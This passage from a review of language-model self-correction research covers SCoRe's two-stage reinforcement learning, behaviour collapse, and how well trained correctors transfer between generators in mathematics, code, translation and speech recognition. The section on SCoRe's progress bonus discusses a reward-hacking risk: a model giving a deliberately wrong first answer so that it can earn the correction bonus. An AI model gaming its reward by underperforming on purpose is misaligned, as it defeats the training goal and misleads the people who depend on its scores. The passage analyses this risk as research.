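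| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the four versions taught the model to fix many more mistakes. STaR's examples all showed a wrong answer being corrected, and the model trained on them changed 35% of its correct drafts to wrong answers, more than the untrained model did. Pair-SFT did best, but nearly all of its improvement over the untrained model came from making fewer correct answers wrong.

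Adding training examples in which both the draft and the revision are right prevented most of the cases where STaR made a right draft wrong, but it also halved the number of wrong drafts STaR fixed. With Pair-SFT, adding such examples left a model that neither fixed nor broke any drafts.

Kumar and colleagues call this failure "behaviour collapse": a model trained to revise learns to repeat its first answer almost unchanged. They checked for it by counting the edits between drafts and revisions. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of a solution, but the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

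The other failure they identified is distribution shift. Later papers use both diagnoses. For example, *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses them to interpret its results on program repair.

### Fixed drafts and the model's own drafts

To look for distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues measured how often the Pair-SFT model corrected two sets of drafts during training. The untrained model had written one set, which stayed fixed. The model in training wrote the other, so those drafts changed as it learned. As training went on, the model corrected the fixed drafts much more often on training problems and slightly more often on new ones, but it corrected its own drafts on new problems much less often.

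These measurements count corrections as a share of all problems, so they would also fall if the model wrote fewer wrong drafts. That probably explains little of the drop, since Pair-SFT's first-attempt accuracy on the test set hardly changed. The experiment doesn't separate two other explanations. The model may have learned to correct mistakes that it then stopped making, or it may be worse at detecting its own mistakes, whatever they are, as Wu and colleagues suggested. The second effect would have been weaker on the fixed drafts, which came from a slightly different model.

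A comparison on programming supports the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a separate set of programming problems, then tested it on MBPP-R and HumanEval. In MBPP-R, the model repairs faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, while in HumanEval it writes a program and then revises it.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt | Net gain |
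|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe, but it made its own programs worse when it revised them. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the model's current drafts is important.

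The contrast is weaker than it looks, because every program in MBPP-R starts out wrong, so a model can't lose points there by breaking correct ones. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Pair-SFT fixed 7 programs and broke 10, a net loss of three. But it also fixed only about 10% of its own faulty programs, compared with 17% for the untrained model, so breaking correct programs doesn't fully explain the contrast.

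All of these tests used one model with shared weights, so they do not measure how well a separate corrector works on a frozen generator. The fixed drafts are a closer comparison for that arrangement, and Pair-SFT improved on those. Kumar and colleagues' practical objection to separate correctors is that someone has to build a system that serves several models, though they grant that the approach can be convenient.

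### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning avoids out-of-date drafts because the model writes a new draft for each training attempt. Kumar and colleagues first tried a simple version that rewarded the model only when its second answer was right. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model changed its answer less often as training went on.

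A model can earn the same reward by correcting its first answers or by getting them right and repeating them. Suppose one model gets 60% of the training problems right at first and revision raises this to 90%. Another gets 90% right at first and repeats every answer. Both earn an average reward of 0.9 for their second answers, so the reward doesn't favour the model that revises, though only that model has learned something it can use to correct a wrong answer on a new problem.

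Repeating the first answer is probably also easier to learn than revising it. The same weights produce both answers, so an update that makes a right second answer more likely tends to make a right first answer more likely too. Once a model nearly always repeats itself, it seldom writes a changed answer that RL could reward. Training on current drafts therefore solves distribution shift but not behaviour collapse.

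### Stage I: improve the revision while holding the draft still

SCoRe deals with collapse in two stages. Let x be the problem, y₁ the first answer, p the instruction to look for an error, and y₂ the second answer. The model π writes y₁ from π(· | x) and then y₂ from π(· | x, y₁, p), so the second answer depends on the first. Stage I maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL( π(· | x), π₀(· | x) )

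where r is again 1 or 0 and π₀ is the model before training. Only the second answer earns a reward, and this KL penalty applies only to the first answer. The model can't do much better by improving its draft and repeating it, because the penalty holds the draft close to what the untrained model would have written. To earn more, it has to turn wrong drafts into right answers.

β₂ was 0.1 in the mathematics runs and 0.25 in the programming runs. A general penalty, β₁, applied to both answers with a weight of 0.01. Abbasloo and Cheng used the same 0.1 and 0.01 when they re-implemented SCoRe. With small models, the stronger penalty can make the reward fall to zero, as it did in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025).

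Stage I of SCoRe resembles training a corrector for a frozen generator, except that the same weights generate and correct the answers. It worked as intended on Gemini, which kept changing its answers instead of starting to repeat them. But the first answer hardly improves during this stage, so SCoRe needs another one.

### Stage II: reward both answers, with a bonus for improvement

Stage II starts from the model that Stage I produced and trains both answers together. It maximises the average of

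r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α · ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) − β₁ · ( KL₁ + KL₂ )

KL₁ and KL₂ are the KL terms for the first and second answers. The new term, the bonus, is positive when revision fixes a wrong answer, negative when it makes a right one wrong, and zero otherwise. The table gives the total reward before the KL penalty for a moderate bonus of α = 2 and for α = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used in both mathematics and programming.

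| First answer | Second answer | No bonus | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |

Without the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns the same reward as fixing a wrong answer, because each pair of answers contains one right answer. With the bonus, fixing a wrong answer earns much more. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, also rewards a second answer for improving on the first.

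In some SCoRe runs, Kumar and colleagues had the model revise both its own new drafts (on-policy) and answers the untrained model had written earlier (off-policy). Adding the earlier answers helped most when training data were scarce.

### Could the bonus reward a deliberately poor first answer?

In the table, a wrong answer followed by a right one has a higher total than two right answers whenever α is above 1. A model that could already solve a problem would therefore do best to cheat by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

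SCoRe avoids this by assigning credit to each answer separately. According to the appendix, the reward for the first answer affects only the words of that answer, and the bonus affects only the words of the second. With α = 10, a wrong first answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, regardless of the second answer. All 11 points for a correction go to the second answer, so training never directly reinforces a wrong draft for making the correction possible.

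The same weights still produce both answers, so the bonus could affect the first one indirectly. The results show little sign of this. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. On HumanEval, it was 52.4%, two programs below the untrained model, a difference too small to mean much.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adding 80% of the second answer's reward to the first answer's, with α = 1, and the model collapsed into repetition as before. This run couldn't have revealed cheating, because the first answer would have earned 1.6 if it was wrong and the second was right, but 1.8 if both were right. With α = 10, those rewards would be 8.8 and 1.8, so the model would gain by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. Anyone who adapts SCoRe needs to keep the bonus out of the first answer's reward.

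This assignment of credit also simplifies the bonus. r(y₁) is fixed before the model writes its second answer, so −α · r(y₁) is the same for every possible revision of that draft. In this type of RL, adding the same constant to the reward for every possible output doesn't change the average update. On average, then, the bonus multiplies the second answer's reward by 1 + α, or 11 when α is 10. This makes revision count for much more than the first answer or the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress, but most of its effect probably comes from this extra weight. It may also have other effects because individual updates are noisy.

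### Results on mathematics and programming

On 500 MATH problems held out from training, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained with SCoRe got 60.0% right at first and 64.4% after revision. It fixed 29 of its 200 wrong answers (14.5%) and broke 7 of its 300 right ones (2.3%). Before training, it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and broke about 30% of its right ones.

The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. It comes from comparing SCoRe's net gain of 4.4 points with the untrained model's loss of 11.2:

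| | Untrained | SCoRe | Contribution to the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 4.6% | 5.8% | +1.2 points |
| Right answers broken | 15.8% | 1.4% | +14.4 points |
| Net gain | −11.2 | +4.4 | +15.6 points |

More than nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The 1.2-point gain understates the rise in the fix rate, because SCoRe's better first attempts left fewer mistakes to fix.

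The comparison also depends on asking the untrained model to revise its answers, which made them much worse. A user who had noticed this would have kept the first answers, which scored 52.6%. SCoRe's final score is 11.8 points higher, of which 7.4 come from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing mistakes. Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe training fixed 25 programs and broke 5, while the model without SCoRe training fixed 13 and broke 8. SCoRe's net gain was 15 programs larger, and 12 of those came from extra fixes. The model had trained on a different set of programming problems, so it wasn't just recalling answers from training. Its accuracy after revision was 64.6%, compared with 56.7% without SCoRe training.

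The published examples include both small repairs and complete rewrites. One problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its draft, the model multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In the revision, it replaced 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, and then multiplied to get 24, which gives the correct remainder of 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote out more steps when it revised a calculation. In a programming example, a function for counting odd and even digits failed on negative numbers because it treated the minus sign as a digit, and the revision removed the sign first.

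The model changed no right answers to wrong ones on the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Its net gain was similar across the three harder levels.

### Which parts of SCoRe matter

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method and tested each version on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
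| RL on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus in Stage II | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| No first answers from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

For someone deciding whether to use SCoRe, the most important comparison is with RL on single answers. A model trained that way reached 61.8% without revising, and asking it to revise lowered its accuracy. SCoRe scored only 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems out of 500, and had to write two answers to each problem. The full method still has the best result in the table, but ordinary RL achieves most of the same improvement over the untrained model.

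Removing either Stage I or the bonus cut the gain from revision roughly in half but did not eliminate it, so each safeguard gives some protection against collapse on its own. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because each version has a single score and the differences amount to about ten problems.

The last row is the best evidence for training on current drafts. When the first answers in training no longer came from the current model, revision raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, or one problem. First-attempt accuracy hardly changed, so the loss was almost entirely in revision. This comparison is more direct than the Pair-SFT experiments because the rest of the method stayed the same, but it still involves a model whose drafts change as it learns to revise them.

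Replacing RL with STaR in Stage II lowered both scores by at most about six points, even though training began from the same Stage I model. Kumar and colleagues note that other researchers had found that models learn about equally fast with either method when they give only one answer. They think samples from the current model matter more for revision because it offers more ways to earn the reward without learning the intended skill.

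### More attempts and a smaller model

Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini to make two attempts, then let it make up to ten. Accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They suspect that after several revisions the model was working from answers unlike those it had seen in training. The model trained with Pair-SFT did not improve after the second attempt, and the untrained model never improved on its first attempt.

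Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make three attempts. They split Stage I into two parts. One trained the second attempt while keeping the first fixed, and the other then trained the third while keeping the first two fixed. Stage II trained all three attempts, with a bonus whenever an attempt improved on the previous one. The table shows their results on MATH.

| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
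|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| After training the third attempt | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| After Stage II | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

By the end of Stage I, two revisions added 6.6 points of accuracy. After Stage II they added only one point, because the first attempt had become almost as accurate as the third. A user can now get nearly the full benefit from a single answer, but final accuracy rose by less than a point. On two other sets of mathematics problems, Functional MATH and the much harder MathOdyssey, revision still added about two points after Stage II.

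## Does a corrector still work when another model writes the drafts?

When an engineer replaces the generator but keeps the trained corrector, most of the corrector's benefit should disappear if it mainly learned the old generator's habits. If it learned what a good answer looks like, it should help almost any model, including models released after it was trained. A third possibility is that skill with one source of drafts predicts little about skill with another. For example, Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemini model repaired PaLM 2's programs but made its own programs worse.

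Most available tests change both the kind and number of mistakes in the drafts. The most informative tests keep the number roughly constant.

### From GPT-Neo to GPT-3

Welleck and colleagues used the correctors they had trained on GPT-Neo's programs to revise programs written by two versions of GPT-3. For GPT-3 Instruct, the stronger version, they also trained new correctors on its own samples. The fix rates in the table are calculated from their accuracy figures.

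| Test | Training drafts from | Test drafts from | Generator alone | Wrong drafts revised | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | GPT-Neo | GPT-Neo | 49.02% | 78.24% | 57% |
| Multitask | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 | 46.70% | 80.00% | 62% |
| Multitask | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 90.90% | 40% |
| Multitask | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 92.75% | 52% |
| GSM8K | GPT-Neo | GPT-Neo | 8.57% | 24.22% | 17% |
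| GSM8K | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 | 6.96% | 24.30% | 19% |
| GSM8K | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.00% | 13% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.92% | 14% |

The original GPT-3 was about as accurate as GPT-Neo on these problems, and the correctors fixed its mistakes slightly more often than GPT-Neo's. Changing the source of the drafts therefore did not lower the fix rate when accuracy stayed about the same. The fix rate fell only with GPT-3 Instruct, probably because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems. Training on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts reversed much of that drop on Multitask but added less than a percentage point on GSM8K, about 12 of 1,319 problems.

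All of these tests revised only wrong drafts, so they couldn't show how often the corrector breaks right ones. If the correctors moved from GPT-Neo broke right answers as often as they did on GPT-Neo's drafts, GPT-3 Instruct would lose about 2 points on Multitask and 4 or 5 on GSM8K. Even the corrector trained on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts would at best leave the Multitask score unchanged. The original GPT-3 would still gain about 29 points on Multitask and 15 on GSM8K, because it had fewer right answers to lose.

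The toxicity test doesn't have this gap, because the corrector revised every output. Welleck and colleagues trained the corrector on GPT-2 Large, and it reduced that model's rate of toxic continuations to 2.6%. The same corrector reduced the rate from 38.3% to 2.7% for GPT-2 XL, from 18.2% to 2.5% for GPT-3, and from 27.5% to 2.3% for GPT-3 Instruct.

Toxicity correction may have transferred so well because a corrector can recognise an insult whichever model wrote it, while finding a mistake in a calculation may require solving part of the problem. But the final toxicity rates would also be similar if the corrector mostly ignored the drafts and wrote its own polite continuations, so we can't tell from toxicity scores which happened.

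### One corrector on eleven generators

Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on a wider range of generators, eleven in all. Aligner had been trained on drafts from six of them: Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2 Chat. The other five were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B (an open model trained for safety) and Llama2-70B-Chat. The table shows each group's average gain with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

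| Test | Six that supplied drafts | Five that did not |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 25.5% | 16.0% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 33.9% | 17.4% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 13.5% | 19.3% |
| E-Dialogue, empathy | 95.1% | 67.4% |
| DialogSum, reasoning | 71.7% | 35.4% |
| TruthfulQA, reliability | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The models that supplied training drafts gained more than the other models on five of the seven measures. The corrector's familiarity with their drafts may explain this, but the two groups also differ in strength and safety training. On BeaverTails, two of the suppliers, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-33B, had much room for improvement and gained 47.0% and 55.9% in harmlessness. The other four suppliers averaged under 13%, less than the five models that supplied no training drafts.

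The DialogSum results are clearer evidence that strength matters more than familiarity. Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat gained 83.5% and 70.1%, about as much as the models that supplied drafts, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained 6% to 11%. None of these five models had supplied drafts, so familiarity can't explain the difference among them.

The corrector was more familiar with some of the five models than others. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had written many of the revisions in its training data, so it had learned to produce text like theirs. It still improved GPT-4's answers, perhaps because GPT-4 writes differently when it edits under written principles than when it answers a user.

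The 7-billion-weight Aligner lowered four of the 77 scores. On HarmfulQA, helpfulness fell by 1.0% for Vicuna-33B, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat, although the first two had supplied drafts for its training. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.2%, and it also fell slightly with the smaller and larger Aligners. These scores subtract losses from wins, so a score can be positive even if the corrector made many answers worse.

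The paper's abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% across the empathy and reasoning tests, while its main text gives an average gain of 21.9% on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The 21.9% figure is more relevant to an engineer who wants more helpful answers to sensitive questions.

The newest generator Ji and colleagues report on is GPT-4 Turbo. A 2-billion-weight Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions that corrects for length. Later correctors have also helped agents built on stronger models, such as GPT-5.5 and o3. One of these correctors, Thought-Aligner, helped with o3 even though it hadn't trained on o3's thoughts.

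These later gains came mostly from changing what an agent would do or refuse to do, and a small corrector can learn to make that change without matching the generator's ability. The gains are not evidence that a small corrector could find mistakes in a strong model's mathematics. Even when the goal is general helpfulness, a small corrector can make answers worse, as the Aligner-style model did with those of a DPO-trained Llama.

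### When machine translation became neural

Translation researchers began training correctors for other systems' drafts long before chatbots. They call the task automatic post-editing, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition in it. For years the drafts came from phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from stored fragments. In 2018 the organisers added a neural system's translations of the same kind of text.

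*Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) measured quality by TER, roughly the number of edits per hundred words needed to turn a draft into a human translator's corrected version. The best entry lowered TER by 6.24 points on the phrase-based drafts but by only 0.38 on the neural ones. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz, 2018), which came second on the neural drafts, suggested that neural post-editing might no longer be useful for strong systems specialised in their subject.

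This wasn't a test of moving a corrector, because the organisers supplied training examples for each system. The neural task had less than half as many. Its drafts were also better, and 25.2% of them needed no change, compared with 15.0% of the phrase-based ones. Any edit to such a draft counted as an error. The results from several years suggest that the quality of the drafts mattered most:

| Competition | Drafts from | TER of drafts | Best improvement |
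|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, English–German | Phrase-based system | 24.48 | 4.88 |
| 2017, German–English | Phrase-based system | 15.55 | 0.26 |
| 2018, English–German | Phrase-based system | 24.24 | 6.24 |
| 2018, English–German | Neural system | 16.84 | 0.38 |
| 2019, English–German | Neural system | 16.84 | 0.78 |
| 2019, English–Russian | Neural system | 16.16 | None |

Correctors could barely improve the German–English drafts of 2017, even though these came from a phrase-based system. The comparison isn't exact, because those drafts covered medical text while the other tasks covered information technology. *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Negri and Turchi, 2019) reports that no entry improved the Russian translations, which were already very good. The next year the organisers used general neural systems not specialised for the subject. *Findings of the WMT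 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, 2020) reports that the best English–German corrector then gained 11.35 points. Correctors could therefore improve neural drafts that contained enough mistakes.

Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues suspected that correctors for neural translation also lacked training data (*Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, 2020). They collected 161,000 film and television subtitles that a neural system had translated into German and volunteers had corrected. A corrector trained on these raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with the human version, from 61.88 to 64.53. When they trained it on only about as many examples as the 2018 competition had supplied, BLEU fell below that of the uncorrected drafts. Even when trained on the full set, the corrector damaged drafts that were already nearly perfect.

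They then applied the subtitle corrector to the neural drafts from the 2018 competition, and BLEU fell from 74.73 to 49.05. A corrector trained on the competition's small dataset reached 75.08, and adding the subtitle data raised this to 75.27. The subtitle corrector's fall is the largest in any of these tests, but the new drafts differed in subject (information technology instead of television drama) as well as in translation system. The corrector may have rewritten software instructions in the style of dialogue.

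Another experiment by Chollampatt and colleagues shows that training on drafts from the right system isn't enough. They had the subtitle system translate 5.6 million more lines and paired each draft with an independent human translation instead of an edited version of the draft. A corrector trained only on these pairs lowered BLEU from 61.88 to 50.51.

### Correctors moved between speech recognisers

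Speech recognition provides a cleaner test because researchers can keep the recordings the same and change only the recogniser. In *Adapting an Unadaptable ASR System* (2023), Ma, Qian and colleagues wanted to improve a commercial recogniser without access to its weights. They trained a small T5 model to correct transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper, then tested it on transcripts from a different recogniser, a Conformer-Transducer. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) adds, for comparison, a corrector trained on the Transducer's own transcripts.

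The test recordings were audiobooks, split into a "clean" set and a harder "other" set. Whisper got 7.37% of words wrong on the harder set and the Transducer 6.90%, so they were about equally accurate there. The table gives the Transducer's word error rate with each corrector. In most rows, the corrector received the recogniser's ten best guesses at each sentence.

| Corrector's training drafts | What it reads and writes | Clean | Other |
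|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | | 2.79% | 6.90% |
| Transducer's | Ten guesses, free rewriting | 2.54% | 6.37% |
| Whisper's | Ten guesses, free rewriting | 3.86% | 7.72% |
| Transducer's | Ten guesses, must choose one | 2.42% | 6.15% |
| Whisper's | Ten guesses, must choose one | 2.62% | 6.65% |
| Transducer's | One guess, free rewriting | 2.94% | 7.00% |
| Whisper's | One guess, free rewriting | 2.78% | 6.92% |

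With ten guesses and free rewriting, the corrector improved drafts from the model it was trained with but made another model's drafts worse. The word error rate includes any mistakes the corrector introduces, so it would show if the corrector broke more words than it fixed, which Welleck and colleagues' mathematics scores would not.

When the corrector had to choose one of the ten guesses, the moved corrector improved results instead of worsening them, though its gain was only a third to a half as large as the matched corrector's. This method also combines the corrector's score for each guess with the recogniser's, using a weight the researchers tune, so the recogniser's score can decide the choice if the corrector is unreliable. The matched corrector also did better with this method, so the safeguard has little downside even when the generator hasn't changed.

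The last two rows complicate the case for training a corrector on drafts from the model it will correct. With only one guess to read, both correctors made the transcripts worse, though the one trained on Whisper's transcripts did slightly less harm. Moving a corrector to another model was therefore a disadvantage only when it read ten guesses. Ma and colleagues found that their corrector had learned to rely on the order of the guesses. Reversing the order raised Whisper's corrected error rate from 6.39% to 7.18%. Part of what failed to transfer may have been this reliance on how Whisper orders its guesses, rather than knowledge of its mistakes.

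The Transducer made almost no errors on the recordings it had been trained on, so the researchers had to blank out parts of the audio to produce enough mistakes to train a corrector on its transcripts. This matched corrector might have had a bigger advantage if it had been trained on more natural mistakes.

A corrector can also make drafts worse when only the subject changes. Whisper's corrector, trained on audiobooks, raised the error rate on TED talks from 3.89% to 4.56% when it could rewrite freely. The Transducer made many more errors on TED talks, and its corrector lowered the rate from 13.53% to 12.00%. As in translation, the weaker drafts were easier to improve.

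A more capable general model can sometimes make up for having no training on a recogniser's mistakes. GPT-4, given only instructions and a list of guesses, cut the Transducer's error rate on the harder audiobooks from 6.90% to 5.79%, better than any of the trained correctors. On Whisper's transcripts of the same recordings, it reached 6.67%, worse than the trained corrector's 6.39%. It also introduced errors into Whisper's TED transcripts, which were already good, and raised their error rate.

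Speech researchers also have an easy way to produce matching drafts. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) studies correctors trained this way. A speech synthesiser reads correct text aloud, and the recogniser transcribes the audio, making its usual kinds of mistakes. An engineer who changes the recogniser can repeat the process on the same text, although synthetic voices may cause different mistakes from real ones.

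### Are models better at correcting someone else's mistakes?

The tests so far ask whether unfamiliar drafts make correction harder. Another line of work suggests that a model's own answers are the hard ones to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition it appears in the user's message, and in the other it appears at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. For example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the answer already given is 3. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

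blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

When correcting errors in grade-school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time if the error was in the user's message and 65.5% if it was in its own answer. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%. The fourteen open models in Tsui's main test, which don't write out long reasoning first, had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy.

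| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's answer | In the model's answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 GSM8K problems, errors added by GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems, real errors by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could fix many of the errors that they left alone. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, most answers contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction, while data from reasoning models contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were mathematical.

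Tsui also found evidence of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. He recorded how they differed between the two conditions, then shifted them towards the user-message condition while the model processed an error in its own answer. This raised accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

These results don't show that models correct other models' mistakes better than their own, because the tested model made none of the errors in either condition. The conditions differ only in whether the error appears in the user's turn or the model's, and Tsui limits his claim to that difference. Putting the error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn, so it may solve the problem again without looking for the mistake.

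Tsui ran a smaller test on errors that three models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented the same errors in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This effect is much smaller than the headline figure, and some of it may come from the models getting a second try. The models rarely fixed real mistakes of their own, whether the mistakes appeared in their output or in a user's message. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that inserted errors are much easier to catch.

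The blind spot is a weak reason to add a second model to a current system. A separate corrector always receives the draft as input, which avoids the problem, but a single model can also avoid it if the system pastes the model's draft into a new message. In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let h_t be the model's internal state after t words. They multiply together the effects of each state on the next:

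F = J₁ · J₂ · … · J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_{t−1}

The spectral radius ρ of F determines whether a small disturbance eventually grows or fades. According to their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the effect of a model's own error then never fades. A word such as "Wait" restores correction if its effect on the internal state, relative to the size of that state, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

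The argument has serious problems. When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work in exactly the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu use a ρ of 0.95 to explain why "Wait" works, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. They also assume that the model generated the internal errors, although Tsui inserted errors as text in both conditions.

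The reported results are also inconsistent. One table gives an untreated blind spot of 64.5% across four text models, but the rates listed separately for those models average 35.7%. Tsui's explanation from training data has much better support, because changing the data changed the behaviour.

### A test that would count broken answers

An experiment needs several generators from different model families with similar accuracy to separate the effect of a corrector's familiarity with the drafts from the effect of the generator's strength. An engineer would hold out at least one generator, train a separate corrector on drafts from each of the others, and train one more on a mixture of their drafts with the same total size as each single-generator set. Every corrector would then revise all the drafts from every generator, including any held out, without an answer key to prevent changes to correct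 drafts.

The results should give fix and break rates separately for each pairing of corrector and generator. Even generators with equal accuracy may fail on different problems, so the fairest comparison of fix rates uses problems that both got wrong. Break rates must be measured on large samples, because small differences matter when most drafts are right. If 95% of drafts are right, a break rate of 4% instead of 2% by itself lowers final accuracy by almost two points. With 1,000 right drafts from each generator, a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

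Another control would be to give each corrector the same problems with no draft, or with a draft for a different problem. If a corrector did equally well, it would be solving the problems itself, and its success with a new generator would not be evidence that it can correct drafts.

An engineer who changes the generator could also use the two rates to decide what to do with the old corrector. If it fixes as many drafts as a new corrector would but breaks more, restricting its output may be enough, as it was in speech recognition. If it fixes fewer, it probably needs training on the new generator's drafts.

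## Does training on a model's own drafts reliably produce revision?

A model trained on its own current drafts doesn't learn to fix mistakes it no longer makes, but it may still not learn to revise well. Gemini gained 4.4 points from revision when Kumar and colleagues trained it on mathematics with SCoRe. Two other teams have since used SCoRe to train open models, with weaker results. Several later methods do better, either by giving the model more examples of successful corrections or by changing what earns a reward.

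### SCoRe on other models

Abbasloo and Cheng implemented SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B to compare it with their own method. They kept SCoRe's two stages, instruction to look for an error, KL penalties and bonus weight of 10, but used far less training data. From 2,629 questions in mathematics, science, code and general reasoning, they selected the 476 that the untrained model got right in 5% to 60% of its attempts. The original mathematics run used about 12,000 problems, according to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen for 250 steps and Gemma for 100, split evenly between the stages, and ran everything three times.

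Their test was different too. After answering, the model wrote an argument against its own answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. It then judged the argument and gave a final answer. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen, first answer | Qwen, final answer | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
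| RL on single answers | 54.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| RL on a second attempt, in one stage | 54.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| RL on judging its answer, then answering again | 54.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

With SCoRe, accuracy still fell from the first answer to the second, but by less than in the four rows above it. On Gemma, SCoRe's first answers were also about four points less accurate than those from RL on single answers. The accuracy of SCoRe's first answers had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs, compared with 0.5 or less for the other trained models.

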